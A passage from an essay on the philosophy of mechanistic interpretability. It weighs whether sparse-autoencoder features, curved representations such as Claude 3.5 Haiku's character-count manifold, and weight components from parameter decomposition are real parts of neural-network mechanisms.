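Separate "blue" and "square" features reconstruct $x$ exactly, with a total activation of $1 + 1 = 2$. A single "blue square" feature, pointing halfway between them, also reconstructs it exactly, with an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The sparsity penalty is therefore 29% lower for the compound feature. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can represent every combination using six features, while a larger one can give each of the nine combinations its own feature, which lowers the penalty. The larger dictionary would then contain no feature for "blue", even if every later layer of the model read colour and shape separately.

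Feature absorption is a related problem. Paulo and Belrose describe an example from 2024 work by David Chanin and colleagues, in which a dictionary has a general feature for words that start with the letter L and a specific one for "lion". Training favors fewer active features, so the "lion" feature can come to carry the first-letter information too, while the general feature stays at zero on "lion". The general feature's label then has exceptions that nobody would guess from its activations. An experimenter who ablated the general feature on "lion" would see no effect and might wrongly conclude that the model was not using the first letter.

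Some of these phenomena damage realism more than others. Incompleteness doesn't count against the features researchers have found, since a list of organs that omits the spleen can still be right about the heart. Splitting is also compatible with realism, because parts of mechanisms usually have parts of their own, as the heart has chambers, and nothing on Kaiser's checklist requires an entity to be indivisible. Composition and absorption are more serious because they can make the same feature active on a token in one dictionary and inactive on that token in another, and the sparsity penalty, rather than anything in the model, can determine which result we get.

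### Random networks and random dictionaries

A further control is to apply the procedure to a network that has learned nothing. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Thomas Heap and others did this in 2025 with randomly initialized transformers and still obtained plausible automatic descriptions of the features. This can happen because even a random network produces different activations for different words, so a dictionary can contain features that respond to particular words, and these are easy to describe.

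Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the control with a random GPT-2, and descriptions again scored highly. But over a wide range of matching thresholds, dictionaries for the trained model kept a large group of stable features, while in dictionaries for the random model that group collapsed and unstable features dominated. The architecture and the autoencoder's settings were the same in both cases. This difference is the study's best evidence that stable features reflect something the model learned rather than something an autoencoder would find in any network.

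Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made the dictionary random instead of the model. They trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B in which either the encoder weights or the decoder directions stayed at or near their random starting values. These partly random autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones:

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
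|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of automatic descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The researchers conclude that the standard measures cannot certify that a dictionary has found meaningful features. The result doesn't show that trained dictionaries find nothing, because the random ones could still learn a good deal. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A direction that started perpendicular to a genuine feature could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, not much below the 0.7 that the seed studies count as a match.

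Artificial data allow a more direct test, because the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, four types of autoencoder all explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

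When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, another type of autoencoder, recovered 3 of the 3,200. So autoencoders can find the true features under favourable conditions, but we can't tell from reconstruction accuracy whether they have. In the seed studies, the two types were equally stable across seeds in GPT-2, so their features may reappear in similar numbers without being equally close to the true ones.

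### What clamping a feature shows

The case that dictionary features are real looks strong by Hacking's standard, because researchers can use them to change what a model does. The best example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to errors in computer code. Templeton and colleagues first identified it from the texts that activate it, which contain misspelled variable names, division by zero and similar mistakes. They then clamped the feature to three times its maximum while the model read correct code, and the model produced an error message. When they clamped it to minus five times its maximum on code with a bug, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the bug.

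The label predicted the effects of both interventions, although the researchers had chosen it without using any. That is better evidence than the clamped model's output describing itself as a bridge, because the interventions controlled a specific judgement in both directions.

Still, successful manipulation identifies a direction only approximately. Pushing the stream by an amount $a$ along a direction 46 degrees away from $d_i$ also moves it by $0.7a$ along $d_i$. Two dictionaries with somewhat different "code error" directions could therefore both produce error messages. The partly random dictionaries did as well as the trained ones in targeted edits, which suggests the same thing. Physicists, by contrast, don't have a range of slightly different particles that would serve as well as electrons.

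Whether a dictionary is useful is also a separate question from whether its features are real. Korznikov and colleagues cite several negative results from 2025, including one by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, in which sparse autoencoders underperformed on practical tasks. These results are a reason to choose other tools for those tasks, but they are weaker evidence that the features aren't real. A dictionary could list real features but omit the ones a task requires, and a simple classifier trained for the task could beat it by exploiting correlations that the model's mechanism doesn't use.

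### Realism, instrumentalism and real patterns

A realist about features thinks that they are in the model before anyone trains an autoencoder, and that a good enough dictionary would list them. This view explains why half the features in GPT-2 reappear with almost every training seed, why these features matter more to the model's predictions than the others, and why they largely disappear when the model's weights are random. It is less able to explain why the other features don't reappear and why dictionary size affects which features are found. Realists can attribute both problems to the method, but they then need a way to recognize the true dictionary, and reconstruction accuracy is not enough to identify it.

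Paulo and Belrose prefer to treat a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up activation space, and Leask and colleagues advise trying several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. This is instrumentalism about features. Lines of longitude would be just as useful if they started from Paris instead of Greenwich, and a dictionary can likewise be useful without being unique, so the failures to find canonical units don't count against instrumentalism. But we wouldn't expect 96 groups working independently to choose mostly the same lines of longitude, so the agreement between seeds needs an explanation. An instrumentalist who explains it by the structure of the activations has accepted part of the realist's view.

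Daniel Dennett's idea of real patterns falls between these positions. In a 1991 paper, he argued that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing them item by item. The same data can contain several real patterns, and people can choose between them according to how much error they will accept for a simpler description. On this view, "San Francisco" and the eleven finer features that replace it can all be real, as can "blue" and "blue square".

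Dictionaries of mostly random directions can explain 79% of the variance, so economy alone is too weak a standard for neural networks. A feature should at least describe the activations better than random directions do, and it should help predict the effects of interventions. By this standard, features can be more or less real. The case for a stable feature with large, predictable effects is strong, while the case for an unstable feature is weaker than the case for the subspace it belongs to.

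A mechanism includes whatever uses the activations, as well as the activations themselves. Suppose one dictionary has "blue" and "square" while another has only "blue square", and both reconstruct the stream equally well. If a later attention head reads colour and ignores shape, "blue" is a component of the mechanism for colour words and "blue square" is not. The usual training loss doesn't distinguish the two dictionaries, because it compares the stream only with its reconstruction and doesn't depend on the weights that read the stream. Researchers would have to change the colour alone and observe the effect. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point with two iron filings, one magnetized and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. They also note that if two properties, such as sentiment and topic, always change together in the data, the data can't be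 used to separate them.

Dennett's standard therefore works best when combined with the realist reply that Kaiser describes, which starts from a precisely specified phenomenon. The question of whether this model uses colour separately when it completes these sentences has a useful answer, though the question of whether "blue" is real in general may not.

The evidence on the Golden Gate Bridge feature is mixed so far. The feature responds to the bridge across languages and in pictures, and clamping it has the effect we would expect from its label. But its weak activations are much less specific, and its place in the dictionary depends on the dictionary's size. Even if the feature passed every remaining check, it would be a real property of the residual stream, like the voltage across a neuron's membrane, and not an entity.

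## Curved representations: how a model counts characters in a line

The Golden Gate Bridge feature varies in strength but represents one thing. A quantity such as the position in a line of text can take many values, and a network may arrange these along a curve. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied such a curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. (A manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional counterpart.) The curve is another candidate for a part of a mechanism, distinct from both a single direction and a collection of unrelated directions.

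### When to start a new line

Much of the text that language models learn from, such as source code and old emails, has lines of limited width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict a line break whenever the next word won't fit. People can see how much room is left, but a model receives only tokens, which don't come with character counts.

Suppose the lines of a document hold up to 50 characters, and the current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs nine more with its space, which would make 51, so the model should break the line. If the next word were "tin", the line would reach only 46 characters and the word would fit.

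The model therefore needs the number of characters so far in the line, the line width and the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted the correct line breaks with high probability by the third line.

### The character count as a curve

The simplest way to store the count would be along one direction, with a larger value for a larger count. In Haiku, a weighted sum of the stream's entries after layer 1 predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. This result fits storage along one direction but doesn't rule out a curve. A gentle arc, for example, also has a direction along which position steadily increases.

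A crosscoder's dictionary contained ten features that respond to the character count. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, another between about 45 and 65. For most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths narrow down the position. The ranges widen as the count grows. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place.

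They then averaged the residual stream at layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the 150 averages. The averages formed a single twisting curve, which looks similar to a helix in three dimensions. Mixing neighbouring features in the right proportions closely reproduces this curve, though the reproduction has slight kinks near the features' own directions.

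Several attention heads build this curve together. In layer 0, the output of each important head lies almost along a straight line, and the curve appears only when these outputs are added together.

### Rotating one curve against another

Each line-break token represents the width of the line it ends, on a second curve like the first. Some attention heads, called boundary heads, compare this width with the character count of the current line. A boundary head computes its query from the count at the current token and its key from the width at the previous line break. Its $W_{QK}$ matrix twists one curve relative to the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the line break when the current line is nearly full.

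A circle gives a simplified version. Represent a count of $i$ by the point $v_i = (\cos i\varphi, \sin i\varphi)$, where $\varphi$ is a small angle, and a width of $k$ by $v_k$ on the same circle. If the head rotates the count by $\varepsilon\varphi$, the score is

$$(R\,v_i)\cdot v_k = \cos\big((k - i - \varepsilon)\varphi\big)$$

As long as the counts and widths stay within one turn, this score is highest when $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the line width, so one fixed rotation works for every document. A one-dimensional code would not allow this, because the head could only scale, shift and multiply the count and the width. Multiplying them would give 42 characters in a 50-character line the same score as 21 in a 100-character line.

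A single circle separates nearby character counts poorly. If $\varphi$ is 1.8 degrees, a line 20 characters away from the target still scores 0.81 out of 1. If we add two circles that turn two and three times as fast, and average the three scores, the result falls to 0.27. Three circles take up six dimensions. The model's curve is not exactly a set of circles, but Gurnee and colleagues found that a construction of this kind fits it nearly as well as any with the same number of dimensions.

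Haiku uses several boundary heads with different offsets. One of them gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, and the others distinguish these cases. The outputs of all the heads add up to a third curve, which represents the number of characters remaining and lies mostly in two dimensions.

Near the end of the model, the room left in the line and the length of the next word occupy almost perpendicular subspaces. A single direction can then compare them, for example by adding 1 for each character in the next word and subtracting 1 for each character of room. With 8 characters of room, "aluminum" gives 9 − 8 = 1, so the line should break, and "tin" gives 4 − 8 = −4, so it should not. On real text, a boundary based on this geometry separated line breaks from other tokens with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

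### Changing the count

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the subspace that contains it in one early layer. The model's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also changed the count in the aluminum prompt by subtracting the average activation for its actual count and adding the average for another count, $c$:

$$x_{\text{patched}} = x - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

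They did this in three neighbouring layers at the last two tokens, using a correspondingly smaller count at the earlier token. Changing the stream only within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

Another experiment tested the counting heads. Some of these heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but they also attend to "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length disrupted the prediction of a line break. The researchers tried 180 two-character strings, and most had only a moderate effect. Strings that drew more of these heads' attention tended to disrupt the prediction more.

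These results are good evidence that the subspace and the heads belong to the mechanism, but they don't determine how to divide the subspace into parts, because replacing $\mu_{42}$ with $\mu_c$ changes the features' activations, the position on the curve and the count at once.

### Features, curve or count?

The inventory of parts depends on which of these we choose, although the boundary head does the same thing in each case.

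| Chosen part | Parts compared | How the comparison appears |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature | ten count features and a family of width features | many weights between pairs of features, largest where the ranges differ by the offset |
| The whole curve | two curves | one curve turned against the other |
| The count | two numbers | a check on whether $k - i$ is close to $\varepsilon$ |

The head calculates the same attention score in every row. If there were also ten width features, the first description would need 100 weights, and the rotation would be a pattern among those weights. Gurnee and colleagues consider the feature description and the curve description two views of the same object, but say that the features impose a "complexity tax" because they divide a simple computation into many pieces.

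The count is the weakest candidate for an entity, because it is the content of a representation and not its vehicle. In the "@@" experiment, the number of characters in the line stayed the same, but the model behaved as if its estimate had changed. This suggests that the distinction matters, because later layers can respond only to the estimate.

The features have a better claim to count as entities, because they seem more stable than many others. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve in much the same way, although some features split according to line width. But the features are hard to interpret one at a time. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on openly available models, reports that automatically generated labels often miss what such features do in counting.

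At each token, the stream is at or near one point on the curve. The whole curve is the set of states the stream can be in at different counts, much as a thermometer's scale shows the temperatures it could read. It is therefore better to call the position on the curve a property of the stream, and the curve the range of values this property can have. The curve is not a continuant that takes part in a forward pass, and the heads remain the active entities. The curve still explains the computation most simply, and it belongs in the explanation because a fixed rotation can work for every width only if the possible states have this shape.

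### Seven points on a circle

Days of the week provide a simpler example. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange the seven days in order around a circle, and the twelve months around another. If Monday is day 0, we can write day $\alpha$ as

$$\mathrm{circle}(\alpha) = \big(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\ \sin(2\pi\alpha/7)\big)$$

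On a circle with Monday at 0 degrees, each day is a turn of about 51.4 degrees. Saturday is day 5, at 257.1 degrees, or (−0.22, −0.97). Adding two days means turning another 102.9 degrees to 360 degrees, or (1, 0), which is Monday. On a straight line, 5 + 2 would give 7, and an extra step would be needed to convert 7 to 0.

Engels and colleagues tested the circles with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they moved the starting day to another point on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole layer's activation. GPT-2 also has a circle but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so a model that has a circle can't necessarily use it for arithmetic.

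Even a model that can do the arithmetic may not do it by rotating the circle, which is how small networks trained on modular addition do it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (*Arithmetic in the Wild*, 2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model combines the two inputs in layer 18, but the researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer at the position where this happens until layers 22 to 25.

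They concluded that the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. When they transferred the relevant activations from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". In the other direction, activations from month questions made the model output the ordinary sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. The addition uses circular representations with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than 7 or 12.

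The two studies are compatible because the weekday circle can carry the starting day, as the earlier interventions suggest, even if the model doesn't rotate it to find the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, inferring the activity from the shape of the representation would have led to the wrong conclusion. The evidence for rotation is better for the boundary heads in Haiku because it comes from the heads' own weights.

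The weekday circle also may not be a continuous curve. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" shifted a day slightly towards its neighbours, as if the circle represented time continuously. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found similar shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of about the same size. Moving the stream halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in another direction changed it by one to two hours.

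When Gupta and colleagues moved the residual stream around the circle at layer 2, later layers changed little near each day and rapidly in between. They conclude that the days behave more like seven separate states than like points on a ring. They caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify a model's natural states, and that days are discrete to begin with. Character counts are whole numbers too, and the experiments on Haiku substituted only the average activations for actual counts, not points between them. But neighbouring counts overlap much more than neighbouring days seem to, since probes for the count are typically off by about five characters. A continuous curve is therefore a more reasonable description of counts than of days.

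### Must a feature be one-dimensional?

These curves have revived a dispute over the linear representation hypothesis. In its popular form, which *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits to *Toy Models of Superposition*, the hypothesis is that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes two versions, one in which every feature has a single dimension and another in which features combine linearly. Combining linearly means that the representation of two features is the sum of their separate representations, and that a feature's representation scales up as the feature gets stronger.

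Engels and colleagues reject only the one-dimensional version of the linear representation hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly allows a linear feature to be a subspace with several dimensions.

Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no choice of axes divides it into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. On the weekday circle, for example, Tuesday and Sunday both have a first coordinate of 0.62. That coordinate can't distinguish the two days, but it restricts the second coordinate to 0.78 or −0.78, so the coordinates aren't independent. In practice, the researchers had to measure degrees of irreducibility. They also acknowledge that the definition is purely statistical, so it doesn't test whether the model uses the feature as a unit.

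Peng, Kleinberg and Garg defend one-dimensional features in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). They prove that if a sparse dictionary of such features describes a model's representations exactly, and the inputs combine the features in enough ways, no other equally economical dictionary can do the same. Any smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many features for some inputs. The theory predicts that larger dictionaries will keep many features of smaller ones. In tests on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in all five larger sizes.

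This supports the idea that many features are stable, but not that every feature is one-dimensional. The proof assumes that small sets of directions are linearly independent, and three directions in the same plane never are. It therefore doesn't cover a dictionary with one feature for each day of the week if all seven features lie in the plane of the circle.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* reports that circles like that of the months can emerge when a network compresses and reconstructs one-dimensional features, so a circle isn't decisive evidence for the other side either. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, nonetheless argue that researchers should treat whole geometric objects as basic units. They found that dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B spread each curve over more features than it has dimensions, and that the roles of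 these features are partly redundant. They suggest that dictionary features are unstable partly because the same curve can be divided among features in different ways.

The components of a mechanism can differ in how many dimensions they need to read. A boundary head needs at least two, because it cannot rotate a one-dimensional code. The final decision to break the line needs only one direction, which compares the next word's length with the space left. Haiku can therefore use a multi-dimensional property and a one-dimensional property at different stages of the same forward pass.

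## Weight components: treating operations as the parts

Dictionary features and curves both come from activations, which are the results of a network's computation. Researchers at Apollo Research and Goodfire have proposed dividing the weights instead, so that each basic unit is an operation the network performs. They call this parameter decomposition, because weights are also called parameters.

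### Sharkey's argument for starting from mechanisms

Lee Sharkey (2025) argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that interpretability inherited its concepts from computational neuroscience, including the ideas that networks represent things, that many neurons can share a representation, and that representations can overlap. The field also inherited neuroscience's standards for what counts as a contribution. Neuroscientists had found a neuron that responds to Jennifer Aniston, and interpretability researchers likewise counted finding a "Donald Trump" neuron as a contribution. But nobody satisfactorily defined "feature", and Sharkey thinks many of the field's conceptual problems result from this.

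In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) find faults in three definitions of a feature. If a feature is any function of the input, "cat or car" is as good a feature as "cat". If it is a property that people can interpret, a network can't have features for concepts that people don't yet understand. If it is a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, the definition relies on one network to explain another.

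They suggest defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. Sharkey concludes that mechanisms are the fundamental units of neural networks, and that computations are more fundamental than representations. This use of "mechanism" is narrower than the new mechanists'. Sharkey's mechanisms are the building blocks of a network's algorithm, so a new mechanist would call them components.

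In a comment on the essay, Adam Shai objected that one could make much the same argument for decomposing activations. He also suspected that people who call features fundamental already mean representations that matter to the mechanism. Sharkey replied that parameter decomposition resembles the older approach because it is meant to solve that approach's problems. The new definition helps only if researchers can use the method to identify mechanisms without first identifying features.

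### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Braun and colleagues start from the idea that a network doesn't use everything it has learned on every input. Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue. They argue that a single vector in parameter space, with one number for every weight, implements this knowledge, even if the knowledge involves neurons in several layers. Removing that vector from the weights should change the output only on inputs that use the fact.

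Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), looks for components that meet three criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** the components sum to the network's original weights.
- **Minimality:** as few components as possible are needed to reproduce the output on any one input.
- **Simplicity:** each component uses as little computational machinery as possible, which means few layers and matrices of low rank.

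The simplest matrices have rank one. A rank-one matrix $uv^\top$ reads how far its input lies along $v$ and writes that multiple of $u$:

$$(uv^\top)x = (v^\top x)\,u$$

At each training step, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then runs the network with only the $k$ most influential components and adjusts them so that the output matches the original network's. The loss also penalizes high-rank components and any difference between the sum of the components and the original weights.

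### Dividing the pentagon

Braun and colleagues tested APD on the small network that stores five features as a pentagon in two dimensions. Each column $W_c$ of its weight matrix is the direction for one feature, so a natural decomposition has one component per column:

$$W = \sum_{c=1}^{5} W_c\, e_c^\top$$

Here $e_c$ has a 1 in position $c$ and zeros elsewhere. Component 1 reads the first input and writes along the first direction. The network reuses $W$, transposed, to reconstruct its input, so component 1 also reads that direction and writes to the first output.

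In the version without interference, the directions have a squared length of 1.45 and the bias is −0.45. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, component 1 alone gives $1.45 - 0.45 = 1$ at the first output and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-0.45) = 0$ at the others. This matches the whole network's output, so the other four components are unnecessary on this input.

APD learned almost exactly these components. Their average cosine similarity with the columns of $W$ was 0.998, although they were on average 0.893 times as long. Training was very brittle in this small network and needed a special adjustment. In a network with 40 features in ten dimensions, the average cosine similarity was 0.996 and the average length ratio was 0.935. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to divide a matrix into rank-one pieces, could find at most two pieces in the pentagon network, because $W$ has only two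 rows.

The components don't correspond perfectly to the features present. When features 1 and 3 occur together, the network responds as if feature 2 were present, and reproducing this error requires component 2. This fits Braun and colleagues' description of components as "steps in the neural network's algorithm" rather than representations of the input.

They also trained a network to compute 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. APD found a component for each function, and each component used several neurons. When the researchers split the neurons between two layers, the components spanned both layers, though more of them computed two functions at once. A weight component can therefore include parts of several neurons and more than one layer.

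### Stochastic parameter decomposition

APD takes a lot of computing resources because every component is as large as the whole network. It also requires researchers to choose $k$ in advance, and it found the right components only for a narrow range of settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) adds that gradients are often poor estimates of causal importance.

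Their method, SPD, divides each weight matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents, which can outnumber the matrix's rows and columns. Small trained networks replace the fixed $k$. They predict each subcomponent's causal importance, $g_c$, on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). SPD then multiplies every subcomponent by a random number between $g_c$ and 1:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top, \qquad m_c \sim \mathcal{U}(g_c, 1)$$

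Training pushes the importances towards zero while requiring the output to stay the same. If a subcomponent has an importance of 0, SPD must therefore be able to remove all or any part of it without changing the output.

This is a stricter test than removing all the unimportant subcomponents together. If two subcomponents make opposite contributions to the output that cancel, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it. SPD usually removes different amounts of each, so it has to count both as important.

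SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy models and in two harder ones on which APD performed poorly. But an operation may need several rank-one pieces, perhaps in different layers. The researchers could easily see which pieces belonged together in the toy models, and they left a general method for grouping them to later work.

### Language models

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method, VPD, keeps SPD's random ablation and adds adversarial ablation, which searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage. They divided all 24 matrices other than the embedding and unembedding into subcomponents. Of the 38,912 available subcomponents, 9,972 were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token position.

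In one layer, a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. One head does this most strongly, and researchers would ordinarily call it the previous-token head. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, so the operation seems to belong to the pair of subcomponents rather than to that head. The two are causally important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, so the network uses some operations on nearly every token.

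The decomposition is far from exact. Running the model with only the important subcomponents raised its prediction loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off for importance. The original model had reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training. Adversarial ablation, which searches for harmful removals, also shows that some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents matter a great deal. The divergence from the original model's output was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness to such removals is necessarily desirable.

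The largest language model the approach had been applied to by late 2026 appears to be Qwen-3-8B, with about eight billion parameters. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decomposed only one of its matrices, the attention output matrix in layer 17, into 36,864 components. They also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components. Removing one query–key pair of these GPT-2 components from an S-inhibition head in the indirect-object circuit substantially reduced the head's attention to the repeated name.

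ASPD learns weight components and a dictionary of activation features together, and uses each feature to switch one component on or off. To test interpretability, ASPD's designers showed a language model several texts that activate a component and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. For components from Qwen, it succeeded 57% of the time with ASPD and 22% with VPD, where chance is 20%. Because ASPD's designers ran this comparison, it doesn't settle how well VPD could do on large models with other settings.

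ASPD scales better partly because its loss doesn't require its components to sum to the matrix, although they must still reproduce the matrix's output on the model's activations. Sharkey had relied on the sum requirement to guarantee that no mechanism would be missing.

### Comparison with transcoder units

A transcoder is a sparse network that researchers train to predict a layer's output from its input. Each unit reads along a direction $w$ and writes along another direction, $d$:

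$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(w^\top x + b), \qquad \text{output} = f\,d$$

Like a transcoder unit, a rank-one weight component reads one direction and writes another, but it has no threshold. If the input's value along the reading direction is 2, and the transcoder unit has no bias, both write twice their output direction. If the value is −0.5, the transcoder unit writes nothing, while the weight component writes −0.5 times its output direction.

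According to Braun and colleagues, the threshold filters out interference from overlapping features. APD instead has to determine whether the interference affects anything later in the network. ASPD's switches narrow the difference, because its reconstruction of a matrix's output is

$$\hat{y} = \sum_c g_c\,(v_c^\top x)\,u_c$$

If $g_c$ is 1 when $v_c^\top x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, each term is a transcoder unit without a bias. Cao and colleagues therefore treat transcoders as a special case of parameter decomposition, which supports Shai's suspicion that the two approaches are more similar than they seem.

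Transcoders can add units more freely than SPD or VPD can. A transcoder can split a simple linear operation into more and more specialized units. If SPD or VPD did this and marked only one of the pieces as important, the random ablation would leave the others partly switched on and spoil the output. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by varying the number of available subcomponents from half to four times that of their main decomposition. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder units in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

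A transcoder unit, like a dictionary feature, belongs to a second network, not to the model. A weight component is made of the model's own weights, but no nonlinearity separates it from the other components in the same matrix.

### Is there one correct decomposition?

Infinitely many sets of matrices sum to the same weights. For example, the matrix that leaves every two-dimensional vector unchanged is

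$$I = e_1e_1^\top + e_2e_2^\top$$

Any other pair of perpendicular unit vectors would give the same sum. If every input lies along $e_1$ or $e_2$, this pair best satisfies minimality, because each input needs only one component. If the inputs are spread evenly over the plane, no pair is better than another, and Braun and colleagues would prefer a single two-dimensional component. The same weights can therefore have different components depending on the inputs researchers use.

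The answer also depends on how researchers weigh the criteria. VPD's loss has five terms, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they aren't confident that their choices are optimal. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes an alternative, local loss landscape decomposition, which reconstructs gradients rather than weights. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of simplicity privileges layers, because it can give a higher rank to a computation spread over several layers than to essentially the same computation in one.

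Another commenter on Sharkey's essay asked what happens if two unrelated mechanisms both need the full strength of the same weight. If the weight is 3, two components that each contain all of it would sum to 6. The method could put the 3 in a third component that both mechanisms use, but then neither mechanism is a single component. With enough sharing, the only component left would be the whole model. How often networks share weights this way is an empirical question.

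Cao and colleagues address non-uniqueness by tying weight components to activation features. This adds evidence about what the model reads and writes, but dictionary features themselves vary with the training seed and dictionary size. The approach also reverses Sharkey's order of explanation, in which researchers first find the mechanisms and then define features by them.

### Entity, capacity or activity type?

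A weight component resembles an entity by Kaiser's checklist because it persists across inputs. Researchers can also edit it. For example, Bushnaq and colleagues changed how their model predicts emotions by editing subcomponents by hand.

But Kaiser distinguishes an entity from what it is able to do. Her example is the sarcoplasmic reticulum, which stores calcium in a muscle fibre and can release it because its membrane contains channels and pumps. The component $uv^\top$ has no comparable structure that gives it its ability, since specifying $u$ and $v$ just specifies what it would write for any input.

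This makes a weight component look more like a capacity of the weight matrix. That also fits the earlier classification of directions as properties of the residual stream, since a matrix, like a vector, can be divided into components in many ways. If researchers could show that one decomposition was correct for a given phenomenon, the case for calling its components parts would be stronger.

The phrase "steps in the algorithm" suggests a third answer, that a weight component is a type of activity, such as attending to recent tokens. But Kaiser's activities are occurrences, not types. Suppose $v = (1, 0)$ and $u = (0, 2)$. On the input $(3, 1)$, the component writes $(0, 6)$, and this writing is an activity. On $(0, 1)$, it writes nothing, although its weights are the same. Its capacity to write is not exercised on the second input, so by Kaiser's standard that capacity is not a component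 of the mechanism there.

Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish a subcomponent's causal importance from how strongly it responds to the activations. A subcomponent can write a large vector that later layers suppress, in which case the network has exercised that subcomponent's capacity without affecting the answer. The average of 205 per token position therefore counts only the subcomponents the model needs, and many others may have been active. Researchers need both measurements to say which weight components contributed to a particular answer.

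## Modular addition: computational parts and the hardware they run on

The steps of a network's algorithm are easiest to identify when the task is simple arithmetic. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. They then worked out in unusual detail how the network does this, and explained it in terms of angles, sines and cosines. These are not material objects, so the network is a hard case for the view that mechanisms have physical parts.

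### Addition as rotation

The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. It receives two numbers and an equals sign as three tokens and scores each of the 113 possible answers at the equals sign. Each number is a separate token, so the input doesn't show that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the possible sums, and after about 10,000 passes through these it also got nearly all the others right.

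Let $p$ be the modulus and let $w = 2\pi k/p$, where the whole number $k$ is a frequency. According to Nanda and colleagues, the network does the following:

1. The embedding matrix places each number on a circle, so that $a$ has the coordinates $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine the coordinates of $a$ and $b$ into those of their sum:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\cos wb - \sin wa\sin wb$$
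$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\cos wb + \cos wa\sin wb$$

3. The output weights compare the result with every possible answer $c$ and give it the score

$$\cos\big(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p\big) = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc$$

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer.

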